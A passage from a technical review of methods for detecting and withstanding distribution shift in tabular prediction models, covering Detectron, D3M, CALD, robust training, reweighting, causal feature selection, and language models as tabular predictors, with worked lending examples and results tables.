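4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 on 100 batches of source rows that the original model did not train on.
5. Raise an alarm if the share for the new batch exceeds 95% of the shares for the source batches.

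A second version of Detectron replaces the share in step 3 with the entropy of the models' average prediction. Ginsberg and colleagues tested both versions on heart-disease records from several hospitals, where the model is much less accurate on the target. The table shows how often each method detected the shift at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

| Method | 10 rows | 20 rows | 50 rows |
|---|---|---|---|
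| Deep-kernel MMD | 9% | 12% | 27% |
| Black box shift detection | 13% | 22% | 46% |
| Classifier two-sample test | 15% | 51% | 98% |
| Detectron, disagreement | 24% | 57% | 82% |
| Detectron, entropy | 45% | 88% | 100% |

Detectron's entropy version is clearly the most sensitive with few rows, though part of its advantage over MMD and BBSD may come from using XGBoost where they used a neural network. The experiment does not show whether Detectron ignores harmless shifts, because the shifts in all three of the paper's datasets are harmful, and a method that detected every change in the inputs would have got a perfect score.

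Disagreement is also an imperfect sign of harm. Applicants who owe two million may well default, as the first tree predicts, even though a second tree can easily predict the opposite. Conversely, the covariate shift in the lending example lowers accuracy by 9 points but probably wouldn't trigger Detectron. The training table has plenty of high-debt borrowers, most of whom defaulted, so a second model that contradicted the original on them would make many extra errors.

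Detectron also needs the training data throughout deployment and trains new models for every batch. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) introduces D3M, which avoids both requirements. D3M trains a neural network whose last layer outputs a probability distribution over the scores for each class. To check a batch, it draws scores from this distribution, converts them to class probabilities, and picks a class at random for each row according to those probabilities. The disagreement rate is the share of rows where this class differs from the network's usual prediction. D3M repeats the draw many times and compares the highest disagreement rate with the highest rates for source batches.

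If the scores are not rescaled, the expected disagreement rate of a single draw is one minus the average highest class probability (D3M can rescale the scores to make the draws more varied). D3M is therefore close to a monitor of the model's average confidence. In the lending example, a model with accurate probabilities would have an expected disagreement rate equal to its error rate, which is 16% in the source and 25% after the covariate shift. But a network that becomes more confident far from its training data could have a lower disagreement rate on the most unusual batches, unless the uncertainty in its last layer offsets this.

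On the heart data, D3M detected the shift in 38% of batches of 10 rows, 25% of batches of 20, and 69% of batches of 50. These rates varied greatly between runs, with standard deviations of 19 to 33 percentage points. The comparison with other methods gives D3M an advantage, because D3M ran with a false-alarm rate of 10%, while the figures for its competitors match those Ginsberg and colleagues published for a rate of 5%. The comparison also omits Detectron's more sensitive entropy version.

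Hospital records provide a more relevant test because they include a harmless shift. Nguyen and colleagues trained a network on records from before 2018 to predict death within 14 days, then applied it to each later half-year. Its performance hardly changed, and D3M raised few alarms compared with other methods. When they trained on patients aged 18 to 52 and added increasing shares of other age groups to the test batches, performance fell, and D3M detected the shift about as well as the other methods. A user would want both results, but they come from one set of records and appear only in charts.

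### CALD: disagreement for pretrained models

Detectron and D3M assume a model trained for one task. TabPFN and TabICL aren't trained that way, and retraining them would take a great deal of compute. In 2026, Nguyen and colleagues proposed Calibrated Anchor-Loss Disagreement (CALD), which adjusts only the decoder, the small final part of the network that turns internal values into class probabilities.

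The user first sets aside some labelled source rows as anchors, which are not part of the context. CALD then takes a batch of source rows without their outcomes, records the model's predictions for them, and adjusts the decoder for 50 steps of gradient descent to reduce the sum of two losses:

- The anchor loss is the average of −log p(y|x) over the anchor rows, where y is the true outcome. It is low when the model gives the true outcomes high probabilities.
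- The disagreement loss is the average of −log p(c|x) over the batch, where c is any class except the one the model originally predicted. With more than two classes, it also averages over the possible values of c.

CALD records the anchor loss after the last step, restores the original decoder, and repeats the procedure with other source batches. The experiments used 50 batches of 128 rows, and the losses from these batches form the calibration record. CALD then runs the same procedure on a new batch and raises an alarm if the final anchor loss is lower than about 95% of the losses in the record.

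It may seem odd that a low loss triggers the alarm. If the batch resembles the anchors, changes that make the model contradict its predictions on the batch also make it worse on the anchors, so the anchor loss stays high. If the batch is unlike the anchors, the two aims interfere less, and the decoder is freer to fit the anchors. In one step with learning rate η, the anchor loss changes by approximately

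−η (‖gₐ‖² + gₐ·gₑ)

where gₐ and gₑ are the gradients of the anchor loss and the disagreement loss. Suppose ‖gₐ‖² is 1 and η is 0.001. If gₐ·gₑ is −0.8 for a source batch, 50 steps lower the anchor loss by about 0.01. If it is zero for a shifted batch, they lower it by about 0.05.

The false-alarm rate has a simple upper bound. If the new batch comes from the source, its loss is equally likely to take any place in a ranking with the K calibration losses. For a target false-alarm rate of α, the probability of an alarm is therefore at most

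α + 1/(K + 1)

With α = 5% and K = 50, the bound is 7%. For example, if any loss below the third-lowest calibration loss triggers an alarm, the probability of an alarm is 3/51, or 5.9%. The user must choose the anchors, context rows and settings without looking at the new batches, and keep them the same throughout.

### CALD on 14 datasets

Nguyen and colleagues compared CALD with 15 other methods on the 14 datasets they had used to re-test Drift-Resilient TabPFN. Seven of the shifts are harmful, lowering accuracy by more than 4.8 points, and seven are harmless. A method is right if it raises an alarm for a batch from a harmful shift or raises none for a batch from a harmless shift. Each method's threshold gives a false-alarm rate of 5% on source batches.

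Averaged over the 14 datasets, CALD was right 76% of the time with TabICL, ahead of the best competitors at 70%, but only 62% of the time with TabPFN. The paper's claim that CALD reliably detects harmful shifts is based on results from whichever model did better on each dataset, and a user couldn't know in advance which one that would be. On photographs of birds, for instance, CALD detected the shift 99% of the time with TabICL and 46% with TabPFN.

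Five of the seven harmful shifts come from the image and text datasets, and results on the ordinary tabular datasets are less favourable. The table below compares CALD with relative Mahalanobis distance (a variant of the distance described earlier), GradOrth (a score based on gradients) and a nearest-neighbour distance.

| Table | Loss of accuracy | CALD, TabPFN | CALD, TabICL | Relative Mahalanobis | GradOrth | Nearest neighbour |
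|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (Adult) | −9.4 points | 100% | 100% | 69% | 83% | 0% |
| Hospital readmission, diabetes | −2.3 points | 8% | 0% | 59% | 77% | 0% |
| Credit card default | 2.8 points | 0% | 76% | 92% | 69% | 0% |
| Income (American Community Survey) | 3.1 points | 98% | 42% | 72% | 86% | 23% |
| Bank marketing | 4.4 points | 2% | 0% | 5% | 2% | 0% |
| Heart disease | 15.6 points | 71% | 71% | 47% | 23% | 99% |
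| Forest cover | 83.5 points | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Average | | 54% | 56% | 63% | 63% | 32% |

CALD's clearest success was on the Adult data, where accuracy rose and CALD never raised an alarm, while 12 of the 15 other methods always did. Accuracy also rose on the diabetes data, yet CALD raised an alarm for at least 92% of batches. It raised one for nearly every batch of the bank data too. The shift there lowered accuracy by 4.4 points, which is just below the cut-off for harm, but a bank might well want to know about it.

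On the heart data, 10 of the 15 other methods detected the shift more often than CALD, but some of them, such as the nearest-neighbour distance, raise an alarm for almost any shift. Averaging over all seven tables gives more weight to avoiding false alarms, because five of the shifts are harmless. If harmful and harmless shifts count equally, CALD scores 64% with TabPFN and 65% with TabICL, compared with 66% for the relative Mahalanobis distance and 62% for GradOrth. The evidence that CALD balances detecting harmful shifts and ignoring harmless ones better than other methods therefore comes from the image and text data.

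The tuning also makes these results hard to interpret. Nguyen and colleagues chose the learning rate separately for each combination of dataset and model, using batches they knew were shifted. A real user has no such batches, and the bound on false alarms doesn't cover this procedure. They report that a fixed rate gives similar detection on average and keeps false alarms close to the bound. The tuning may also explain some of the cases where CALD correctly raised no alarm. For TabPFN on the American Community Survey, the procedure fell back on the lowest learning rate, at which the anchor loss hardly changed with the shift. The 98% in the table may therefore reflect low sensitivity more than an ability to recognise harmless shifts.

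Nguyen and colleagues also prove that shifted batches lead to lower anchor losses on average if the network's internal values for the new rows are nearly unrelated to those for the anchors. They estimated whether this condition held on ten benchmarks, and it held on none. When they measured the gradients directly, however, the two losses conflicted less on shifted batches in nine of the ten. This supports their explanation of how CALD works, but does not guarantee that it will detect a realistic shift.

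CALD raises alarms on harmless shifts for the same basic reason as the input tests. The final anchor loss depends on where all the new rows lie, while accuracy depends only on how many fall in the region that the model gets wrong. In an experiment with artificial data, Nguyen and colleagues moved the rows along the boundary between two classes, which does not reduce accuracy. CALD performed close to chance for a move of 0.7 standard deviations, as it should, but raised alarms for moves of 2.1 or more.

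They suggest requiring a second signal, a drop in the model's confidence, before raising an alarm. They measure the drop by subtracting the average highest class probability on the new batch from the average probability the model gives the true outcome on source rows. These two averages differ even without a shift. In the lending example, a model with accurate probabilities gives the true outcome an average probability of 76% in the source, but its average highest probability there is 84%. Using the highest probability for both populations would fix this. That average falls from 84% to 75% under the covariate shift, which matches the loss of accuracy.

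### Why concept shift needs outcomes

Estimating accuracy from confidence works only if the model's probabilities are still correct for the new population. When the public scheme in the lending example starts to cover missed payments, the applicants look the same as before, so the model's average confidence stays at 84% while its accuracy falls to 76%.

No other monitor that doesn't use outcomes can do better here. Every method in this section computes its result from the source data and the new inputs. If p(x) is the same before and after the change, so is the distribution of new batches and of any result computed from them. A monitor with a false-alarm rate of 5% will therefore raise an alarm for 5% of the batches after the scheme starts, as it did before. More rows or a better statistic won't help, for the same reason that no training method could do well on both populations when the same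 inputs led to opposite outcomes.

In the example of concept shift in *Explanation Shift*, Mougan and colleagues train a second model on the target data's outcomes and compare its explanations with those of the first. The comparison can show which columns have changed their relation to the outcome, but a user with enough outcomes to train a second model can also measure the first model's accuracy directly.

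Ginsberg and colleagues write that covariate shift is the only kind of shift that can be identified without outcomes. Strictly, though, an alarm shows only that the inputs have changed, not why. In the auditor's file, a pure label shift raises the share of high-debt rows from 20% to 30%, and a test on the inputs can't distinguish this from a covariate shift with the same effect. Real concept shifts often come with changed inputs too, as between American states, so a monitor may raise an alarm at the right time. But the size of the change in the inputs need not be related to the size of the loss.

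A modest number of outcomes is enough to detect a large drop in accuracy. A random sample of about 150 new loans with known outcomes would give an 80% chance of detecting the fall from 84% to 76%, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The main difficulty for a lender is delay, since it may take months or years to find out whether a borrower defaults.

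## Training and reweighting for robustness

A lender that expects its model to do worse in a new state can train the model differently or correct its predictions afterwards. Its options depend on what it knows about the target population, which is the applicants in that state. It may know nothing about them before it opens a branch. Once people apply, it has rows of data about them, but their outcomes come later.

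### Training for the worst case

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over the source rows. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) considers a set B of distributions that the target might have, and minimises the loss on the worst of them:

min_θ max_{Q∈B} E_Q[ℓ(f_θ(x), y)]

where θ stands for the model's parameters and ℓ for the loss on a row. The choice of B determines which shifts the model can withstand. In the version based on conditional value at risk (CVaR), B contains every subpopulation that makes up at least a share α of the source, so training minimises the average loss over the worst α of the rows. The χ² version limits how much the weights that turn the source into Q can vary.

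DRO doesn't require specifying in advance which subpopulations matter, but because each row includes its outcome, the worst rows are the ones that the model gets wrong. The rule in the lending example is wrong on 16% of rows, so the worst 20% of rows include all the errors, and the error rate among them is 16/20, or 80%. For any rule with an error below 20%, the worst-case error is five times the average error, so the rule with the lowest average error also has the lowest worst-case error. In practice, DRO does produce different models from ordinary training, because training uses smoother losses than a count of errors, but these models are not guaranteed to be more accurate on a real target.

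Group DRO narrows the set B to mixtures of known groups, such as regions or age bands:

min_θ max_g E_g[ℓ(f_θ(x), y)]

It protects against sub-population shift. If the target mixes the same groups in other proportions, its average loss can't exceed that of the worst group. Suppose a source consists of a majority group (90%) and a minority group (10%):

| Model | Error, majority | Error, minority | Average error, source | Average error, groups of equal size |
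|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10% | 40% | 13% | 25% |
| Robust | 18% | 22% | 18.4% | 20% |

The robust model nearly halves the error in the worst group, but its error on the source data is 5.4 percentage points higher. It is the better choice only if the minority makes up more than 31% of the target data.

To train such a model, the program keeps a weight for each group. At every step, it multiplies each weight by e^(η × the group's loss), where η is a learning rate, and rescales the weights to add up to one. It then adjusts θ to reduce the weighted loss. Small groups need extra care because a flexible network can fit their few training rows perfectly. Their training loss is then low and their weight shrinks, although the network may still do badly on new rows from the group. Group DRO also does nothing for groups that the source lacks, or for changes within a group.

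### Looking for relations that stay the same

Other methods use differences between several source environments, such as states or hospitals, to guess what will hold elsewhere. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) splits a network into a part φ, which turns the columns into features, and a final layer w, which turns the features into a prediction. It minimises

Σₑ Rₑ(w∘φ), provided that w is the best final layer for every environment e

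where Rₑ is the average loss in environment e. Suppose lorry owners default more than others in Ohio and less than others in Utah. No single final layer can make the best use of that column in both states, so φ has to discard it. If high debt predicts default equally well in both, φ can keep it. The usual implementation replaces the condition with a penalty, which measures how much each environment's loss would change if the program rescaled the predictions slightly.

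VREx, a version of risk extrapolation (REx), penalises the variance of the losses Rₑ across environments. This can backfire when one environment is harder to predict than the others. In the lender's new branch, the best rule is wrong 25% of the time, compared with 16% at home. The only way to equalise the two error rates is to make the predictions at home worse.

Both methods protect against relations that vary among the source environments. If those environments are Ohio and Utah, a relation that is the same in both may still reverse in Texas, and the methods may not protect against that change.

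Feature alignment instead penalizes the distance between the distributions of the learned features φ(x) in different environments. DeepCORAL compares covariance matrices, another version uses the maximum mean discrepancy, and a domain-adversarial neural network (DANN) trains φ so that a second network can't predict which environment a row came from. Users who have unlabelled target rows can align the source with the target directly.

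Aligning feature distributions between the source and target populations suits covariate shift, but it causes errors if outcome frequencies differ. A loan-default model with perfectly aligned features predicts default equally often in both populations. If 20% of people default in the source and 35% in the target, the model's error rates in the two populations must add up to at least 15 percentage points.

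### Results on TableShift and WhyShift

The TableShift comparison included most of these methods. Gardner and colleagues found weak evidence that several of them narrowed the shift gap, mainly by lowering accuracy on source rows rather than raising it on target rows. None consistently beat boosted trees on target rows. Methods aimed at label shift, such as group DRO with the outcomes as groups, often lowered accuracy on both source and target rows.

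The comparison disadvantages the robust methods because they train multilayer perceptrons, which often trail boosted trees even without a shift. A fair test of the objective itself compares them with a multilayer perceptron trained in the ordinary way. Gardner and colleagues also combined some of the objectives with newer networks and saw no qualitative change, but they describe this test as exploratory.

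On WhyShift, DRO was competitive in three of the seven main settings and fell behind in the rest. Liu and colleagues also found it sensitive to its configuration, which makes sense because the user must choose the size of B, and source data contain no information about how far the target will move. When they used labelled Puerto Rican rows to choose the settings of models trained in California, both DRO and tree ensembles improved markedly, so the benefit came from the target rows at least as much as from DRO. Because hardly anyone in the Puerto Rican data earns $50,000, the tuning may also have favoured models that predict low incomes for nearly everybody.

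Liu and colleagues also tested methods that reweight or resample rare outcomes and groups. With XGBoost as the base model, these methods showed no clear improvement over plain XGBoost.

### Weighting source rows to resemble the target

Unlabelled target rows reveal which kinds of cases have become more common. Importance weighting multiplies the loss on each source row by

w(x) = q(x) / p(x)

where p and q are the input distributions of the source and the target. Under covariate shift, the weighted average loss on the source equals the expected loss on the target. In the lender's new branch, high-debt applicants rise from 20% to 50% of the total, so their weight is 50/20 = 2.5, and that of low-debt applicants is 50/80 = 0.625. The weighted error of the old rule is

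0.8 × 0.625 × 10% + 0.2 × 2.5 × 40% = 25%

which is its true error in the branch.

With many columns, the user can estimate the weights with a classifier that tells target rows from source rows. If π(x) is the estimated probability that a row comes from the target, and there are n source rows and m target rows, then

w(x) = (n/m) × π(x) / (1 − π(x))

For example, if 200 of 1,000 past loans (the source) and 250 of 500 new applications (the target) are high-debt, then π is 250/450 and w is again 2.5.

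Weights are useful for estimating an error, but they may not improve a model, and more flexible models gain less from them. A model that gives everyone the same default probability would learn 20% from the unweighted loans and 35% from the weighted ones, and 35% is right for the new branch. A model that separates high-debt from low-debt applicants would learn default rates of 60% and 10% with or without weights.

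Weighting also makes the data less informative. A common measure of what remains is the effective sample size:

(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

Suppose ten of 1,000 rows have a weight of 50 and the other 990 have a weight of 0.5. The weights add up to 995 and their squares to 25,247.5, so the effective sample size is 995² / 25,247.5, or about 39. The ten heavy rows carry about half the total weight. An estimated error rate of 16% would have a standard error of about 6 percentage points, compared with 1.2 for 1,000 equally weighted rows.

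Capping the weights at 10 raises the effective sample size to 284, but the ten rows then carry only 17% of the weight, so the weighted sample differs from the target population. Reweighting cannot help with applicants who owe more than anyone in the source data, because the source has no such rows to weight.

### Correcting for a changed outcome frequency

After a pure label shift, the user can estimate the new frequency of the outcome from the model's own predictions. The method needs the confusion matrix, which records how often the model predicts each outcome for cases with each true outcome. In the lending example, the model flags 60% of defaulters and 10% of repayers. In the auditor's file, it flags 30% of everyone. If a share q of the people in the file defaulted, then

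0.6q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.3

so q = 0.4, which is correct. With more than two outcomes, the same reasoning gives a system of linear equations.

The next step is to update the predicted probabilities. The odds of default in the population rise from 0.2/0.8 to 0.4/0.6, a factor of 2.67, and each person's odds rise by the same factor. The default probability of a low-debt borrower goes from 10% to 23%, and that of a high-debt borrower from 60% to 80%. These are the true rates in the file, and the correction required no retraining or new outcome data.

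The estimate is less reliable when the model separates the outcomes poorly. Here, the two flagging rates differ by 0.5, so a 2-point error in the share of flagged people becomes a 4-point error in q. If the rates differed by 0.05, the same 2-point error would become a 40-point error.

More seriously, the correction does harm under the wrong kind of shift. In the lender's new branch, where the shift is in the inputs, the model flags 50% of applicants. The equation then gives q = 0.8, although the true default rate is 35%. The corrected model would predict default for everybody and be right 35% of the time, while the uncorrected model is right 75% of the time. The user can't tell from unlabelled rows which kind of shift has occurred, and so needs either a few outcomes or outside knowledge, such as how the auditor selected the file.

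### Wider intervals and adaptation at test time

Unlabelled rows can also improve estimates of a prediction's uncertainty. Conformal prediction measures a model's errors on held-out source rows and sets the width of its prediction intervals so that they cover a chosen share of those rows, such as 90%. On average, the intervals then cover at least that share of new rows from the source.

Suppose a model predicts applicants' incomes to within 5,000 for 95% of low-debt people and 70% of high-debt people. An interval of ±5,000 covers 90% of the source, but only 82.5% of applicants at the new branch. Weighted conformal prediction counts each held-out error in proportion to its importance weight. For a new row x, it uses the smallest width t that satisfies

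Σ wᵢ over held-out rows with errors up to t ≥ 0.9 × (Σ wᵢ over all held-out rows + w(x))

Weighted conformal prediction restores 90% coverage under covariate shift if the weights are accurate. The guarantee is for the average over the target population, so coverage may still be lower for a subgroup such as high-debt applicants. The interval can also become infinite when a new row is very unusual. For example, if 100 held-out rows have an average weight of 1 and the new row has a weight of 50, the total weight is 150. A finite 90% interval would need held-out rows with a combined weight of at least 135, but they have only 100. An infinite interval is useless for a decision, but it does show that the source data contain too few similar cases.

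Test-time adaptation changes a trained model or its outputs as new rows arrive. One common approach for neural networks adjusts some of the weights to make predictions on the new batch more confident. This seems reasonable for photographs, since most have a clear label, but on tables a prediction of 60% may be exactly right, and pushing it towards 100% adds no information. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) report in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* that methods that adapt to unlabelled rows by assuming a particular structure can even swap the labels when the assumption fails.

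DistPFN, a 2026 method by Lee, adjusts the predicted probabilities of pretrained tabular models at test time to correct for label shift. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) compares DistPFN with ordinary TabPFN. Kim, Jo and Chae divided people into four groups by outcome and a yes/no attribute, and measured accuracy in the group where it was lowest.

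DistPFN raised worst-group accuracy from 61.6% to 65.2% for income models trained in Arizona and applied to Massachusetts. It lowered worst-group accuracy by 0.3 and 0.5 points in two other transfers between states, and by an average of 1.3 points on five other tables. Worst-group accuracy is only an indirect test of DistPFN, because the method is designed to suit the actual outcome frequencies and this metric doesn't depend on how common each group is.

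### Do causal columns transfer better?

Another approach is to predict an outcome only from its causes. In theory, such a model has the lowest possible worst-case error if the table contains all the direct causes and the shift can change the columns by any amount but does not change how the causes produce the outcome. By contrast, a model that predicts disease from symptoms may fail when a new treatment suppresses the symptoms.

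In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), Nastl and Hardt tested the title question on 16 tabular tasks, 14 of them from TableShift. They sorted the columns by their relation to the outcome, using published research and a medical practitioner's advice. For diabetes, they classified sex, education, former smoking and marital status as clear causes. A wider "arguably causal" set added obesity, diet and other columns that may both affect diabetes and be affected by it. They classified high blood pressure and heart disease as effects of diabetes.

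Many kinds of model were tuned on each set of columns. Models with all the columns had the highest accuracy on both source and target in all 16 tasks, up to error bars, and the arguably causal set did better than the narrow causal set. The gap between source and target accuracy was generally no smaller with causal columns. In seven tasks, it was significantly smaller with all the columns. The narrow causal set had a clearly smaller gap only for hospital mortality, because the model predicted the more common outcome for everyone. Adding columns that are effects of the outcome to the causal columns improved target accuracy in all five tasks that had them.

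On the eight tasks where they could be run, IRM, REx and three related methods never outperformed ordinary models trained on the arguably causal columns. Algorithms that try to discover causes from data rarely found any.

The result is more striking because TableShift includes only splits on which boosted trees trained on all the columns lose accuracy, which should, if anything, have favoured the causal sets. But the narrow sets were often tiny. The one for hospital mortality had five of the 7,491 columns. In seven of the 16 tasks, models trained on the narrow sets did little more than predict the more common outcome. Sets this small almost certainly omit important causes, so the experiment tests what practitioners can do with real tables. Nastl and Hardt agree that it doesn't contradict the theory.

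In one exception to the rule that more columns are better, some random subsets of columns beat the full set at predicting whether students in new schools would answer correctly. All of them lacked the column for the skill being tested, which is plainly a cause of the outcome, so the exception doesn't support the causal approach.

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, replied that the columns labelled causal were often not stable. In the income data, for example, place of birth and race were among the columns whose relation to income changed most between populations, while many non-causal columns hardly changed. They conclude that the labels were wrong or that unrecorded causes interfered. To show when causal columns do win, they generated data from

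y = ax + s(b·r) + noise

where x is the causal column and r holds the others. In training, s is 1. In one test it stays at 1, and in another it becomes −1. If b·r and the noise each have a variance of 1, and x and r are independent, the expected squared errors are:

| Columns used | s = 1 | s = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Causal column only | 2 | 2 |
| All columns | 1 | 5 |

For other values of s, the errors are 1 + s² with the causal column and 1 + (1 − s)² with all the columns. Using all the columns is better as long as s stays above 0.5, so the unstable relation can lose almost half its strength before dropping it reduces the error. The example is a little odd because r helps to generate y and so looks like a cause whose effect changes, but it does show why the theory and the experiment can both be right. It doesn't solve the practical problem of finding out which columns are stable, which requires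 outcomes from several populations.

A second reply, by Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, in *When Shifts Happen*, blames hidden causes whose distribution differs between populations. Savings played that role in the lending example. A column that neither causes default nor results from it, such as the type of bank card, can still help if it reveals who has savings. Reddy and colleagues report the following accuracies, in per cent, on source and target rows for Nastl and Hardt's three sets of columns:

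| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 81.2 to 69.9 | 84.8 to 76.7 | 85.2 to 77.0 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 80.5 to 69.7 | 81.9 to 73.8 | 83.6 to 73.3 |
| Group DRO | 80.9 to 69.6 | 83.8 to 73.5 | 78.4 to 72.3 |
| IRM | 67.9 to 61.2 | 68.2 to 63.0 | 71.2 to 64.9 |
| VREx | 54.4 to 56.6 | 62.3 to 63.5 | 59.7 to 63.1 |

Every method did worst on the target when it used only the narrow causal set of columns. Using the arguably causal columns instead of all the columns made much less difference, and three of the five methods did slightly better with just the arguably causal ones. VREx was the only method without a positive shift gap, but with all the columns it was 14 points less accurate on the target than XGBoost.

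Causal knowledge may be more useful when the user also has a few labelled target rows. Kostin and colleagues give the example of predicting skin cancer from two causes and two symptoms in a population whose skin tone differs from that of the source population. One symptom is known to depend on skin tone, so a model should leave it out. Nobody knows whether the other has shifted. The user can train two models on the plentiful source data, one with the causes alone and one that adds the uncertain symptom, and use the target rows only to choose between them.

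For linear models, they prove that this requires a number of target rows roughly proportional to 1/Δ, where Δ is the difference between the candidates' errors on the target. Simple cross-validation may need a number proportional to 1/Δ². If Δ is 0.01, these come to 100 and 10,000 rows, ignoring constants. The result assumes enough source data and a limited shift in the inputs. If Δ is too small for the number of target rows, no algorithm can reliably pick the better model, but picking the worse one then adds little error.

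### Robust adaptation of TabPFN

TabPFN's prediction is a weighted average of the context rows' outcomes, so its prediction for someone from a group that is rare in the context may depend mostly on people from other groups. Kim and colleagues (October 2026) apply group DRO to pretrained tabular models. Their method, DR-TFM, needs no target rows or group labels.

In a simulation with two common and two rare groups, the median new row from a rare group placed only 23% of its weight on context rows from its own group. After adaptation, the figure was 56%. The procedure has three main steps:

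1. Divide the training rows by outcome, and cluster each part using TabPFN's internal values. Each cluster serves as a group.
2. Use 70% of the rows as context and predict the rest.
3. Apply group DRO to these predictions, adjusting only a small network that determines how strongly a new row attends to each context row.

In TabPFN-3, the version used in the main tests, step 3 changes 8,320 parameters, or 0.016% of the model. A second version of DR-TFM replaces the groups in the objective with several subsets of the context. It collects TabPFN's predictions from each subset and trains against the worst mixture of those predictions, with slightly altered inputs.

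The table gives accuracy in per cent. The first number in each cell is the average over the four groups, and the second is the accuracy in the worst group.

| Test | TabPFN | DR-TFM, groups | DR-TFM, subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five tables, average | 73.8 / 47.9 | 79.3 / 72.6 | 79.1 / 69.3 |
| Income, Arizona | 78.2 / 59.9 | 78.8 / 70.4 | 79.5 / 69.3 |
| Income, Michigan | 77.7 / 63.5 | 78.9 / 71.9 | 79.3 / 71.4 |
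| Income, Massachusetts | 83.0 / 77.0 | 80.0 / 70.9 | 81.2 / 72.8 |
| Income, Arizona to Massachusetts | 78.0 / 61.6 | 78.4 / 69.7 | 80.1 / 73.8 |
| Income, Michigan to Arizona | 76.8 / 59.1 | 78.5 / 68.8 | 78.6 / 71.4 |
| Income, Massachusetts to Michigan | 79.7 / 71.9 | 78.7 / 66.4 | 78.8 / 70.5 |

DR-TFM's large gains in worst-group accuracy come from its objective rather than the extra training. When Kim and colleagues adjusted the same small network to minimise the ordinary average loss, worst-group accuracy on the five tables was 47.3%, about the same as without adaptation. DR-TFM also raised the worst-group accuracy of four other pretrained models, including TabPFN-3.5, by 15 to 22 points on those tables.

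For models trained on Massachusetts data, both versions of adaptation lowered average and worst-group accuracy in both Massachusetts and Michigan. The largest loss was 6.1 points, in worst-group accuracy in Massachusetts.

These failures suggest that much of the gain elsewhere comes from giving the rare outcome more weight. Each group contains people with a single outcome, so the average over groups weights both outcomes equally, however rare one of them is. A model trained for ordinary accuracy tends to miss many cases of a rare outcome and so scores badly on this average. DR-TFM forms its clusters separately for each outcome, which gives the rare outcome more influence. Lowering the threshold for predicting that outcome would have a similar effect, but the main comparison doesn't include TabPFN with an adjusted threshold. In Massachusetts, TabPFN already classified 77% of the worst group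 correctly, so there was less imbalance to correct.

Neither measure gives the adapted models' accuracy when groups and outcomes occur at their usual frequencies. A bank that expects its applicants to stay the same could therefore lose accuracy by adopting DR-TFM, as happened with the robust model that raised average error from 13% to 18.4%.

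## Language models as predictors on tables

A boosted tree uses only the values in a column, so its predictions would stay the same if a lender renamed "existing debt" to "column 2". A language model can also use the column's name, because it learned from a huge collection of text, including text about debt, default and Texas. This knowledge from outside the training table could help when the source rows don't show how the target differs.

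### How a language model predicts a row

A language model takes text as input, so the user first writes each row as text, a step called serialisation. In *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) begin the text with a description of the task and then list the columns in the form "The [feature name] is [value]". One row of the lender's table becomes "The annual income is 31,000. The existing debt is 22,000. The years in current job is 1."

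The simplest way to get a prediction is to ask for it in a prompt. The model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the user compares the probabilities of the possible answers. If the prompt asks whether a borrower will default, and the model gives "yes" a probability of 6% and "no" 2%, the predicted chance of default is 6/(6 + 2), or 75%. The prompt can include some labelled rows (few-shot) or none (zero-shot).

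Developers can also fine-tune the model by continuing its training on serialised rows and their outcomes. Another option, which takes less computation, is to leave the language model unchanged and use it to turn each serialised row into an embedding, a long list of numbers. Developers then train a small neural network to predict the outcome from the embedding. They can also ask the language model how each column should affect the outcome, and build the answers into a conventional model.

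Under distribution shift, a language model may contain useful information about Texas even if the lender's table has no Texans. It could also help with concept shift. In the lending example, the prompt could mention the public scheme that covers missed payments, which no column records. If the prompt omits the scheme, the language model can't account for it any more than other models can.

### Early claims and a re-examination

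In 2023, Hegselmann and colleagues introduced TabLLM, which fine-tunes a language model on a small number of table rows written as text. They reported that it could beat conventional models when labelled rows were scarce. In 2024, a team that included two of the TableShift researchers introduced Tabula-8B. They fine-tuned the language model Llama 3 8B on T4, a collection of about four million tables from websites and GitHub. They reported that Tabula-8B was 5 to 15 percentage points more accurate than XGBoost and TabPFN across 329 datasets when given few labelled rows.

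*The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (Gorla and Puduppully, 2026) re-tested Tabula-8B on 165 of those datasets, with four labelled rows in each prompt, and compared it with a rule that always gives the same answer.

| Task | Datasets | Median gain over the constant rule |
|---|---|---|
| Two outcomes | 64 | 2.5 points |
| Several categories | 55 | −0.3 points |
| Quartile of a numerical outcome | 46 | 32.6 points |

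In the quartile tasks, the model predicts which quarter of the range of outcomes a value falls into. Eleven of Tabula-8B's 20 best results came from quartile tasks on stock prices. Some of these are very easy because the inputs include the day's opening, highest and lowest prices, and the model has to predict only the quartile of the closing price.

The constant rule is hard to beat on the other tasks because it predicts the most common outcome in the test set, which four labelled rows often don't show. A boosted tree trained on four rows might also lose to it. The main comparison includes no boosted trees, so it does not directly test the claim that Tabula-8B beats them.

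Gorla and Puduppully also asked how much Tabula-8B had gained from training on tables. They fine-tuned the same Llama model on Alpaca, a set of about 50,000 general instructions with answers and no tables. The results below are averages over the 119 datasets without quartile tasks.

| Model | Accuracy | Gain over the constant rule |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 47.7% | −9.4 points |
| Llama 3 8B, general instructions | 58.6% | 1.6 points |
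| Tabula-8B | 63.5% | 6.5 points |

They emphasise that the model trained on general instructions reaches 92% of Tabula-8B's accuracy, but the constant rule, with an accuracy of 57%, already reaches 90%. The model trained on general instructions achieves only a quarter of Tabula-8B's gain over the constant rule. The stronger reason to doubt the rest of Tabula-8B's advantage is that much of it comes from tables the model had already seen.

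The evidence from the quartile tasks is clearer. Gorla and Puduppully fine-tuned the instruction-trained model on another 10,000 examples in the quartile format, from 20 datasets not used in the test. On 14 non-financial datasets, it then beat the constant rule by 6.7 points, compared with 6.5 for Tabula-8B. Tabula-8B still led by 18 points on the 12 financial datasets, but copies of the test data in T4 could explain that lead.

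### Memorised tables

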